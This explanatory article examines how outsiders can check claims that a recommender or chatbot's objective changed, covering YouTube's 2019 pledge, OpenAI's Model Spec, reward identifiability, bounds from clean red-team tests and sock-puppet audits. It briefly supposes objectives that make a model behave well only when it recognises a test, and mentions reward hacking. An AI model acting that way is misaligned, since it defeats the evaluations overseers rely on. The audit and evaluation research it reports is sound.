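# Verifying from outside that a deployed AI system's objective has changed

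## What a company claims when it says the objective has changed

Companies that run recommender systems and chatbots often announce that a system now has a different aim, such as recommending less conspiracy content, delivering adverts more fairly, flattering users less or giving safer answers. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a platform sees. A chatbot is a consumer product that runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The objective of either system is whatever its makers build or train it to score highly on, such as the minutes a viewer will probably watch or a reward given to an answer. Outsiders almost never see the objective, so researchers, journalists and regulators have mostly had to test the announcements by examining the system's recommendations or answers.

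YouTube made one such announcement on 25 January 2019, as Kelleher reported in *Up Next* (2019). A day earlier, BuzzFeed had published a feature on how YouTube's recommendations led viewers to controversial and even prohibited videos. YouTube promised to recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline content", and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, the flat earth and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would affect under one percent of the content on the site and begin gradually, with a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos would stay available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's own subscribers.

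OpenAI made a different kind of claim on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and care for the people their work affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also adjusts some default behaviours and drops most of the old style rules. Other developers have begun to publish similar documents, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing them.

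YouTube's claim is true only if American viewers get fewer recommendations of such videos from channels they do not subscribe to, and YouTube caused the drop. YouTube did not say in the announcement that it had changed what its ranking models predict. OpenAI's claim is more ambiguous. On a narrow reading, it became true when the company published the document. On broader readings, it means that OpenAI now trains its models towards the five values, or even that ChatGPT already behaves accordingly. OpenAI itself ruled out the last reading by conceding that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included the same caveat, next to a statement that the company was training its models to align to the document's principles. A model that fails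 a test of the new Spec therefore does not refute the announcement.

### How a recommender orders what a user sees

Every platform runs on more than one algorithm. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) counts at least six YouTube features that make recommendations, including the homepage, search and autoplay, and treats each as a separate technical product. A single feature usually works in stages. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four for the main feed of X, formerly Twitter. The system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. Machine-learning models then score each post by predicting how the user will engage with it. Filters, some of which run before the scoring and some after, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The last step mixes in adverts.

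X (2026) has published the scoring rule:

Score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(action) is the predicted probability that the user will take a given action, such as liking, replying to or sharing the post, and w is the weight the company gives that action. Blocking the author and reporting the post have negative weights. Changing a weight is one of the simplest ways to change an objective. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X did this in August 2026, when it cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

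Suppose a system ranks two posts using only likes and replies, and a like has a weight of 1. Post A has a 2% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like; post B has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 15% chance of a like. If a reply has a weight of 13.5, A scores 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32 and B scores about 0.22, so A ranks first. If the reply weight is cut to 5.0, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.175, so B ranks first. B also ranks first if the reply weight stays at 13.5 but a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, flags A as borderline and halves its score to 0.16. The user sees the same order in both cases, although only the cut in the weight changed what the system was built to score highly.

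YouTube has both changed its ranking objective and added a filter on top of the ranking score. Before 2012 it ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and then it switched the objective to expected watch time, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. YouTube reported that views immediately fell by 20%. The filter applies to borderline videos. In the company's later account, human evaluators rate videos, a classifier learns from their ratings, and the system demotes whatever the classifier marks as borderline, however many clicks or minutes the video might earn. In its vaguer 2019 announcement, YouTube said evaluators would help to train "the machine learning systems that generate recommendations", which could describe a separate classifier or the ranking model itself.

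A change to the objective is not always easy to separate from a change to moderation or product design. Platforms increasingly feed judgements about a post, such as how likely it is to be hate speech, into the system that predicts engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats demotion on such grounds as a blurring of moderation and recommendation. In 2016 Facebook changed a product setting by adding emoji reactions beside its like button, which anyone could see on the screen. Meßmer and Degeling recount that the company then began to count an emoji five times as heavily as a like, and this new weighting changed the objective.

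### The layers behind a chatbot's answer

Several layers also shape a chatbot's answers. In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the model produces answers, the developer scores them with a reward, and the training process adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The reward may come from human ratings, another model or an automatic check. The training target is the objective the developer uses during training, as distinct from instructions or filters the company adds afterwards.

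A deployed AI system can include a system prompt, safety classifiers and routing software as well as a model. A system prompt is text from the company that the model receives before the user's first message. Safety classifiers are separate programs that inspect the question or the draft answer and can block it. Routing software decides which of several models will reply. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups these three as the system layer and separates them from the model layer, where a company alters the weights, the learned numbers inside the network. A third layer, the surface layer, covers differences between the consumer app and the API, the interface through which other programs query a model.

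Suppose a company announces that its chatbot now flatters people less. It could have removed fawning text from the pretraining documents, which changes the text the model is trained on but not the rule "predict the next piece of text". It could have altered the reward so that empty praise lowers the score. Or it could have left the model alone and added a sentence to the system prompt, set a classifier to catch flattering drafts, sent emotional conversations to a more reserved model, or changed the default in a menu of personalities. Any of these might produce the same cooler answer to the same question, but only the altered reward is plainly a new training target.

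A company can delete a sentence from a system prompt in minutes, and businesses that reach the model through the API may never have had that sentence at all. A classifier stops only what it detects. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the model, which the Spec covers, from the entire product, which also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. A tester who talks to ChatGPT is interacting with the model and these other parts together.

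### Four questions, in order of difficulty

Checking an announcement of this kind means answering up to four questions.

1. Did anything change?
2. Did behaviour move as claimed?
3. Did the company's action cause the move?
4. Did the objective itself change?

YouTube said in the same announcement that it had made hundreds of changes to recommendations in the previous year, so no test was needed to show that something had changed. Outsiders can check whether recommendations changed as claimed by counting how often borderline videos are recommended. But YouTube's own evaluators decide what is borderline, so outsiders have to draw up their own list, which may not match the company's. Establishing the cause is harder still. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019), the single announcement had turned into more than 30 separate changes by December, so the system did not switch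 from old to new on a single day.

Even proof that YouTube caused a fall in borderline recommendations would not show that its system's objective had changed. The classifier could have caused the whole fall while the ranking models went on predicting watch time as before. YouTube reported that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, so a company that cared only about watch time would also have had reason to make that change. More generally, Bekavac and Mayer say that tests from outside can show how a system behaves but not why.

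Anyone can compare versions of the Model Spec and see that the text changed, but that doesn't show whether the models changed with it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of present behaviour and says that training may lag behind it. It is also unclear how much change to expect, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old one. Some provisions of the new Spec are specific enough to test, such as the one saying that the model should not take a side merely because it guesses that the user would like to hear it.

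If a later model does better on that provision, OpenAI may have trained for it, or the improvement may have come with greater general capability. OpenAI has given an example of the latter. An earlier Spec told models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning (training by reward) without needing the advice.

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out training recipes because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. But one section does commit OpenAI to an objective, which is to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. A reader cannot tell from a single answer which reward shaped it, and can at best look across many answers for patterns that a different reward would have produced. OpenAI also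 acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, so a company could change its training target as it claims and see little of the change in use.

### Internal change, external change and the baseline

Finding the cause of a change in a system's behavior requires separating internal changes, which the company makes to its system, from external changes in content, events or users. If the makers of flat-earth videos lose interest and upload fewer of them, YouTube will recommend fewer even though the company has done nothing. Internal and external changes are hard to separate in a recommender because it keeps learning from its users. YouTube says its system learns from more than 80 billion signals a day, so a shift in what people watch changes what it recommends without any engineer changing the code. A chatbot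 with fixed weights does not drift in this way, but the web pages it retrieves, the memories it stores and the questions people ask it all vary over time.

An outsider therefore needs a baseline, a measurement from before the change. Someone who finds that two in every hundred recommendations are borderline in June can't tell from that figure alone whether January was better or worse. A single earlier figure helps only a little, because the share may already have been falling for a year, so a series of measurements is much better. A comparison group also helps. YouTube started its change in the United States, so other countries could have served as one for a while. Companies usually announce a change when they make it or afterwards, so an outsider has a baseline only if somebody was already recording. For chatbots, an outsider can sometimes measure the baseline later, if the company still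 offers the old snapshot, a fixed version of the model that users can call by name. Silent updates, which change behaviour without public disclosure, leave outsiders without even a date to measure from.

Companies publish their own baselines, and these need careful checking. In December 2019 YouTube reported that US watch time of borderline content recommended to non-subscribers had fallen by 70% on average. It compared 28 days in September and October with the period in January when it first took action. YouTube chose both periods, decided which videos counted and held the data. Watch time also depends on viewers as well as the recommender. OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec have a different weakness. The company measures older models against a newer text than the one it had when it trained them, and it accepts that this explains some of the apparent improvement.

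### Ways of testing from outside

Theorists study what any amount of observed behaviour could reveal, even in principle, about the objective behind it. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run scripted accounts that act as users and record what the system shows them. In a panel study, they recruit real people and continuously record their feeds or conversations, while in data donation users hand over the activity records that a company holds on them. Studies of public traces count posts, shares, views and other visible activity, often comparing the trend before and after a known date (an interrupted time series). Researchers can also buy paired adverts that differ in only one respect and see whether the platform delivers them to different people. In scripted conversations, they send the same prepared messages to a chatbot at different times or to different versions of it. Statistical tests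 on model outputs compare two batches of answers to estimate whether the same model could have produced both. With access inside the company, an outside examiner can look at code, training records or the model itself, on terms that the company or a regulator sets.

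## What outputs can reveal about an objective

Even unlimited recordings of a system's behaviour might not reveal its objective, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Researchers first worked this out for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a numerical reward at each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward in the long run.

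### Different rewards, same behaviour

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked when this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a lecture of the same title about the paper, Klassen (2016) shows how reward shaping can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the last move, into the goal. Suppose reward shaping adds 3 points for every move forward along the row. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it earns the most by repeating this forever instead of reaching the goal.

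Ng and his co-authors found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding F to the reward doesn't change the optimal policies. In the bicycle example, γ is 1, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. A move forward along the row earns 3 extra points and a move back loses 3, so the bonuses on a round trip cancel and the bicycle rides to the goal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policies either.

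An observer who sees only the best behaviour therefore can't tell whether the engineer used such a bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best behaviour, unless one assumes more about the environment. That result covers environments in general, and in a particular environment many more rewards may fit the same behaviour.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how many. A reward is partially identifiable if even infinite data would narrow it down only to a group of candidates. For an agent that always takes a best action, the group contains every reward under which the same actions are best. In symbols, R₂ belongs to the same group as R₁ if there is some function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

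E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is a best action under R₁. E is the average over the states that might follow, and Ψ(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards under R₂.

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more. Suppose it chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. The frequency of its second-best action then shows how much worse that action is. If the observer knows how steeply the probabilities rise, two rewards fit the same behaviour only when

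E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

for some potential Φ. What remains unknown is the potential and the way the reward is spread over the possible next states. Economists who model people's choices over time had found much the same ambiguity, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

### The reward behind a chatbot's answers

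A language model resembles the second kind of agent, since it usually draws its answers at random from a set of probabilities. In post-training, developers commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward for answer y to prompt x is r(x, y). The starting model gives that answer with probability p_ref(y|x) and the trained model with probability p(y|x), and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

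p(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so p(y|x) is proportional to the rest of the right-hand side. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[p(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

An outsider can estimate p(y|x) by asking the same question many times, but no number of answers will reveal the last term, because it depends only on the prompt. A developer could add 1,000 points to the reward for every answer to a medical question without changing the optimal model. Outputs can therefore reveal at most the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and only to someone who knows p_ref and β.

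Suppose a question has two answers, one blunt and one flattering, and the deployed chatbot gives the blunt one 90% of the time. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and the penalty β is 0.1, the blunt answer's reward is higher by 0.1 · ln 9, or about 0.22. A different starting model or penalty can give a very different gap for the same deployed behaviour.

| Starting model (blunt/flattering) | β | Reward gap in favour of the blunt answer |
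|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 50/50 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 90/10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 0.1 | −0.24 |

The first two rows differ only in scale. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the optimal model unchanged. In the third row, training had no effect on this answer, and in the last it pushed the model towards flattery, although a user would still see a mostly blunt chatbot.

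A system prompt with an instruction to be direct could also move the starting model from 50/50 to 90/10 without any new reward, because x in the formula includes any hidden text the model receives. A filter that discards eight of every nine flattering drafts and has the model try again could produce the same shift.

Researchers have nevertheless tried to recover rewards from outputs, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. For each model, they then fitted a reward that scored outputs from after this training higher than outputs from before it. The fitted rewards correctly classified 84% and 89% of sentences as toxic or not. But fitting the smaller model's reward produced 60 successive versions, and eight of these did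 similarly well while assigning different values, with some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding clean ones.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a range of plausible rewards, which narrows as they add data. They added paired outputs in five batches and, after each batch, trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the average estimated reward. Training on the first batch's reward produced repetitive text that avoided toxic words by going off topic. From the second batch onwards, toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward. The method also flags unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. It did less well on helpfulness, where the inferred reward scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's in only about 73% of pairs.

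Some of this narrowing comes from the method's assumptions. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, that it ignores the prompt and that its scale is known. These assumptions remove several of the ambiguities above before they look at any data. Both teams also had outputs that the model produced before training, and the public rarely has these for a commercial chatbot. An older snapshot is only a partial substitute, because the company may not have trained the new model from it.

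### What a run of clean tests shows

Measuring how often a system does something is easier than finding out why. Suppose a company says its chatbot no longer gives a certain kind of harmful answer, and a tester sends n independent prompts without seeing one. If the true rate of such answers is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%, which gives an upper limit of about 3/n. If 300 prompts produce no harmful answers, the limit is roughly 1%.

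Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk (cited in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, 2026). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies their bound to language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a tester would still see no harmful answers in 520 prompts about 59% of the time. Sampling alone cannot feasibly confirm very low rates. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing this way that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure.

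Rare answers also make the reward harder to estimate. If the chatbot in the earlier example gave 300 blunt answers in a row, the flattering answer's rate would be below about 1%. With a 50/50 starting model and β of 0.1, the reward gap would then be at least 0.46, but it could be any amount above that.

Comparing two versions of a model takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers for one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. These figures also depend on the prompts being independent, but testers often write many variations on a few templates. With ten similar prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 1% to nearly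 2%.

The limit holds only for the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Drug-safety specialists calculate this limit separately for subgroups such as women or older patients, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If only 30 of 300 clean probes were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish would be about 10%. Kaur compared two public sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A clean test sets no limit on harm in ordinary use without an assumption that links test prompts to real queries.

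Even a perfectly representative sample can miss rare behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A violation rate just under 1% would mean nearly ten million violations in every billion queries. They therefore estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. Most of these experiments read the probabilities directly from the model, so an outsider without that access would have to sample each prompt many times.

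### Refuting a claim and confirming it

If a company says its chatbot never gives instructions for making a certain poison, one genuine transcript with such instructions refutes it. A tester with enough prompts can also refute a claim that flattery has fallen by half, at least for the kinds of prompt tested. Confirming such claims is harder. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that finite tests can find violations and bound behaviour under the test conditions, but cannot single out the objective behind it.

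Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that the results are more probable under one than the other. If a new reward and a new system prompt would each make 90% of answers blunt, a tester who sees 90% learns nothing about which is responsible, and ten million more answers to the same question would not help. The objectives that fit a test's results may include one that leads a model to behave well only when it recognises the test, which the section on scripted conversations discusses.

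A clean result can still be good evidence about the rate of harmful answers. In Kaur's calculations, 520 clean answers multiply the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by almost 14, but multiply the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

A tester can learn more by looking for conditions under which the explanations predict different outputs. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources with different blind spots leaves fewer possible rewards than either source alone. In the chatbot example, the tester could send the same question through the API without the company's system prompt. If the answers return to 50/50, the model's training probably did not cause the bluntness. If they stay at 90/10, the app's system prompt is probably not the cause, though the starting model may always have been blunt.

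Outputs can refute a claim about an objective only if the claim predicts behaviour. "We now train our model to be honest" does not specify how many dishonest answers to expect, so a failed honesty test does not refute it. To make such a claim testable, a company would have to state which answers should change, in which version and by how much.

### When behaviour is all that matters

Users and regulators may not need to know the objective. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine wants an accurate answer, whatever reward produced it. Skalse and colleagues write that identifying a reward uniquely is "often unnecessary", because all the candidates may lead to the same outcome. Similarly, the method in *IR³* (2026) does not need the exact training reward to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. This argument works well for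 common behaviour under stable conditions, since a regulator can measure the behaviour and repeat the test after each update.

The reply is weaker when conditions change. Skalse and colleagues prove this for an observer who learns about a reward in one environment and wants to predict behaviour in another. Let τ₁ and τ₂ describe how actions lead to new states in the two environments, and let L(s, a) be any set of values at all. For any true reward R₁ there is another reward R₂ such that

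E_τ₁[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E_τ₁[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every state and action, and

E_τ₂[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

The two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the first environment, but R₂ can favour any behaviour in the second wherever actions have different consequences than in the first. The theorem shows only that such rewards exist, and a company may have no reason to use one. The result also depends on rewards that vary with the next state, so it does not apply directly to a single answer to a single prompt.

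Language models can have a similar problem with a less extreme reward. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that two rewards may produce identical outputs in training but encourage very different behaviour once the inputs change. A reward for accurate answers and a reward for answers that users like will mostly agree when users can spot mistakes, but will favour different answers when users cannot. Recommender systems have the same weakness. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, recommendations improved and viewing increased, but the two aims would conflict over a genre that people watched for hours and later regretted.

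Even someone who cares only about behaviour sometimes needs to know which part of the system produced it. If an app is blunt only because of its system prompt, tests of the app don't show how the same model will behave for a business that uses it without that prompt. A regulator who relies on behaviour alone has to test each use of the model separately, and again when the users or their questions change.

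## Scripted accounts on YouTube and TikTok

A user's recommendations depend partly on what they have watched. To measure the recommender separately from its users, researchers running a sock-puppet audit choose the viewing histories of their scripted accounts.

### How a sock-puppet audit works

Most sock-puppet audits follow five steps.

1. Researchers create the accounts.
2. Each account watches a chosen set of videos, so that the platform infers an interest from them.
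3. A script records what the platform then recommends.
4. People or software label the recorded items, for example as promoting a conspiracy theory or not.
5. Researchers repeat the procedure with identical accounts, because recommendations vary by chance.

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues ran an audit of this kind in March 2021 (*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, 2021). Each of their bots logged in as a 30-year-old in Virginia and watched 40 videos that promoted one conspiracy theory, for up to 30 minutes each. It saved the recommendations beside each video, usually 20 of them. After every second video it ran five searches, waiting 20 minutes after each so that it would not affect the next. The bot then watched 40 videos that debunked the theory, to test whether the recommendations would recover. In trials, bots with the same script shared only about 70% of their recommendations,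 so the team ran ten bots on each topic. Five annotators labelled 2,914 videos by hand.

The method works best when the researchers themselves make the change they want to study. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had bots watch 40 videos on one topic, such as the far right, then try one of six ways to remove similar recommendations. Control bots only refreshed the homepage. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average, but none of the six ways significantly reduced those beside videos. The bots differed only in what their scripts did, so the researchers could attribute the drop to the click. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of the same kind of button in TikTok's mobile app, adds that a button can have a detectable effect and still do less than users expect.

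An auditor checking a company's announcement has no such control group, because the company usually changes the system for everybody in a country.

### YouTube's pledge, measured every day

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) had a baseline for testing YouTube's January 2019 pledge, because its data collection began three months before the pledge. The study gathered 15 months of recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020, more than eight million in total. Its scripts were simpler than those of Tomlein and colleagues. The scripts used no accounts, viewing history or cookies (the small files by which a website recognises a returning browser), so YouTube treated each request as coming from a new visitor in the United States.

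The team started with the 250 most subscribed English-language channels and followed YouTube's recommendations to other channels until it had 12,000. It kept the news and information channels, about 1,080 of which remained at the end of the study. Every day a script opened each channel's newest video and saved the first 20 "watch next" recommendations. The team then analysed the day's 1,000 most recommended videos.

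A classifier estimated how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory from its transcript, title, description, tags and comments. The researchers ignored videos that scored below 0.5 and counted the others in proportion to their score, so a video that scored 0.75 counted as three-quarters of a conspiracy video. They calculated a raw share of conspiracy recommendations, which treats every recommendation equally, and a weighted share, which gives more weight to recommendations beside popular videos because more people see them.

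The raw share reached almost 10% at the end of 2018, started falling steadily in April 2019 and dropped briefly to 3% at the start of June. The weighted share peaked at about 6%, reached its low in May 2019 and then rose. By early 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the announcement.

Faddoul and colleagues conclude that YouTube did act on its pledge. The timing alone is modest evidence, since the pledge came just after what they call a conspiracy boom, which might have faded by itself. Their figures for individual channels are stronger evidence. The ten channels with the most conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 accounted for more than 20% of the total before that date and less than 0.5% afterwards. Channels picked for their high early figures would probably decline somewhat anyway, but rarely by so much.

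Meanwhile five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% of conspiracy recommendations to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues suspect that YouTube had exempted channels like these from demotion. Their rise also helps explain why the weighted share recovered more than the raw one, because such large channels can draw viewers from mainstream videos.

Faddoul and colleagues offer three possible causes for the rebound. Creators may have learned to get round YouTube's checks, YouTube may have tried to automate checks it had first done by hand, or it may have relaxed its criteria because viewers were unhappy or less engaged. Only the first would originate outside YouTube, and an outsider can't tell from a record of recommendations which explanation is right.

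The choice of topics also affects an audit's result. In this audit, YouTube recommended few videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or the attacks of 11 September, the three examples in its announcement. It still often recommended videos about other theories, such as the claim that aliens built the pyramids. An auditor who had tested only YouTube's examples would have reported a near-complete success.

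### YouTube's reply and its own figures

A YouTube spokesman disputed the study in *Can YouTube Quiet Its Conspiracy Theorists?* (Nicas, 2020), a New York Times article. He said that logged-out recommendations do not represent most people's experience, and that the list of channels was subjective and did not reflect what is popular on the site. The researchers answered that they had chosen the most popular and most recommended news-related channels. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the study for the newspaper, thought it was a valid way to track the rate of conspiracy recommendations over time, but said that without personalised recommendations it could not support conclusions about the effect on users.

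Narayanan's distinction matters for checking a pledge because a script that never changes can reveal a trend even if real users are shown more or fewer conspiracy videos than the scripted account. The trend may still differ between new visitors and people with a long history of watching such videos, and Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure it for people with that history.

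Later work only partly answers the objection about logging in. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) compared bots that logged in with bots that only kept YouTube's cookie, and found no significant difference in the recommendations they received. This helps auditors, because YouTube often asks for a verifiable phone number to create an account. But both kinds of bot had a viewing history, unlike those used by Faddoul and colleagues.

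In a 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and co-authors, a "counterfactual bot" replays a real YouTube user's viewing history and then follows the recommendations by a fixed rule. Researchers can separate the recommender's influence from the user's taste by comparing what the bot watches next with what the user went on to choose. This compares two ways of using the same system, so it does not measure how the system differs before and after a change.

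YouTube's own figures measure views and watch time, while Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reported that the number of views such content got from recommendations had dropped by over 50% in the United States. The 70% fall that the company reported in December was in watch time. Faddoul and colleagues describe both as falls in viewing time and call them mostly consistent with their own results, despite the different measures.

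These quantities can move at different rates. Suppose YouTube halves its recommendations of conspiracy videos from 100 million to 50 million, and the people who still receive them are more interested, so the share who click rises from 1% to 1.5%. Views then fall by 25%, from 1 million to 750,000. If each viewer also watches longer, watch time falls by even less.

The totals also differ. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched on the site. Faddoul and colleagues found that conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of recommendations, but they looked only at recommendations from news and information channels and used their own definition of a conspiracy video. Both figures could be right, but nobody outside YouTube can reconcile them because, as Wired's *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*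 points out, the company will not release the data behind its claims.

### How labelling errors distort a trend

An auditor who labels thousands of videos with a classifier will make mistakes, and these can change the size of a measured fall. Let p be the true share of conspiracy videos among recommendations. The classifier's recall r is the proportion of conspiracy videos it catches, and its false-positive rate f is the proportion of other videos it wrongly flags. If the auditor simply counts the flagged videos, then

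measured share = r·p + f·(1 − p)

The classifier that Faddoul and colleagues built had a recall of 86% on a test set. If its false-positive rate were 2% and the true share fell from 8% to 3%, a fall of 62.5%, the measured share would fall from 8.7% (0.86 × 8% + 0.02 × 92%) to 4.5% (0.86 × 3% + 0.02 × 97%). The auditor would therefore report a fall of about 48%.

| False-positive rate | Measured share before | Measured share after | Measured fall |
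|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 62.5% |
| 2% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 48% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 35% |

The classifier's false positives distort the percentage. They come almost entirely from ordinary videos, whose number hardly changes, so they add a nearly constant amount to both measurements. As a result, a company that had kept its promise could appear to have fallen well short. The missed videos don't affect the percentage, because the classifier misses the same proportion before and after.

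If the auditor knows both error rates, the formula can run backwards:

p = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

This works only if the error rates stay the same. Suppose the true share stays at 8%, but creators adopt new vocabulary and recall drops from 86% to 70%. With a 2% false-positive rate, the measured share falls from 8.7% to 7.4%, an apparent improvement of 15% that YouTube did nothing to cause. The risk is real because this classifier relied on words such as "illuminati", "hoax" and "qanon". A promise to demote conspiracy videos also gives their makers a reason to choose other words.

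Faddoul and colleagues reduced the effect of false positives by counting each video in proportion to its score, so the 48% is not an estimate of the error in their results. They checked the scores against 340 videos they had labelled by hand, and about 70% of the videos with a score of 0.7 were conspiratorial. But they had picked these videos to spread evenly over the range of scores. Real recommendations presumably include far more low-scoring videos, some of them conspiratorial, so the true recall may be below 86%. The researchers expected the shares they reported to be underestimates.

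### An audit that found no overall improvement

Tomlein and colleagues designed their audit partly to repeat one that Hussein and co-authors had run in mid-2019. They reused its five topics and labelling scheme, and added to its list of videos. Since YouTube had made further promises in the meantime, they expected to find less misinformation. They scored each recommended video as 1 if it promoted the conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores. Over all 50 bot runs, the average for the top recommendations went from −0.07 to −0.04, which was not a significant change. Search results did not change significantly overall either.

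| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September attacks | 0.14 | 0.26 | No |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | No |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | about 0 | Worse |

Recommendations about the moon landing improved because the share debunking the conspiracy theory rose from 23% to 40%. Anti-vaccine videos rose from 1% to 8% of recommendations about vaccines, which accounted for 7 points of the change in that topic's score. Videos debunking anti-vaccine claims fell from 29% to 9%, which accounted for another 20. YouTube had promised to recommend harmful misinformation less often, so only the 7 points from anti-vaccine videos count directly against its promise.

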